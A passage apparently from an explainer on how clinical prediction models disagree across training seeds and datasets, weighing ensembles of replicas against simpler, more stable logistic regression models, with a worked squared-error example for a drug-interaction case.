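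The value of this example depends on how often a model that disagrees with all the others is wrong, which the interview doesn't report. With 30 models, unusual suggestions will be common. The proposal also makes more sense for models built from different data than for replicas. A model built from different data may disagree because its data contain information about a patient population that the other datasets lack. Replicas differ only in their random seed, so a summary of the spread in their predictions gives the doctor all the useful information. Abtahi says the approach still needs clinical studies, including tests of whether several opinions overload doctors.

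### Choosing a simpler model

A developer can avoid much of the disagreement by choosing a model that varies less. A logistic regression fitted with a deterministic solver has no seed noise, needs no ensemble, and usually varies less across training samples than a network. Miller and Blume argue that when accuracy is comparable, stability for individual patients should be a main criterion for choosing a model. Comparable accuracy is common on tabular clinical data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* cites a systematic review in which earlier machine learning methods performed no better than logistic regression. However, early clinical studies of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, reported equal or better discrimination.

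The choice is harder when the simpler model is less accurate. Suppose a patient's correct risk is 20%. A regression that misses an interaction between two drugs predicts 14% every time, while a network's predictions average 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The regression's squared error is 0.06², or 0.0036, and the network's expected squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. The network is better for this patient even though it is less consistent. If seeds cause all of its variation, averaging five replicas would cut the standard deviation to 2.2 points and the expected squared error to 0.0005.

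The regression's error would also be harder to notice, because it would recur for every patient taking both drugs, and a regression retrained on new samples would miss the same interaction. Miller and Blume suggest that stability may matter more in routine screening, and flexibility more in telling difficult cases apart. For images, a simple regression on the pixels is rarely a serious alternative, so the practical choice is between one network and several.
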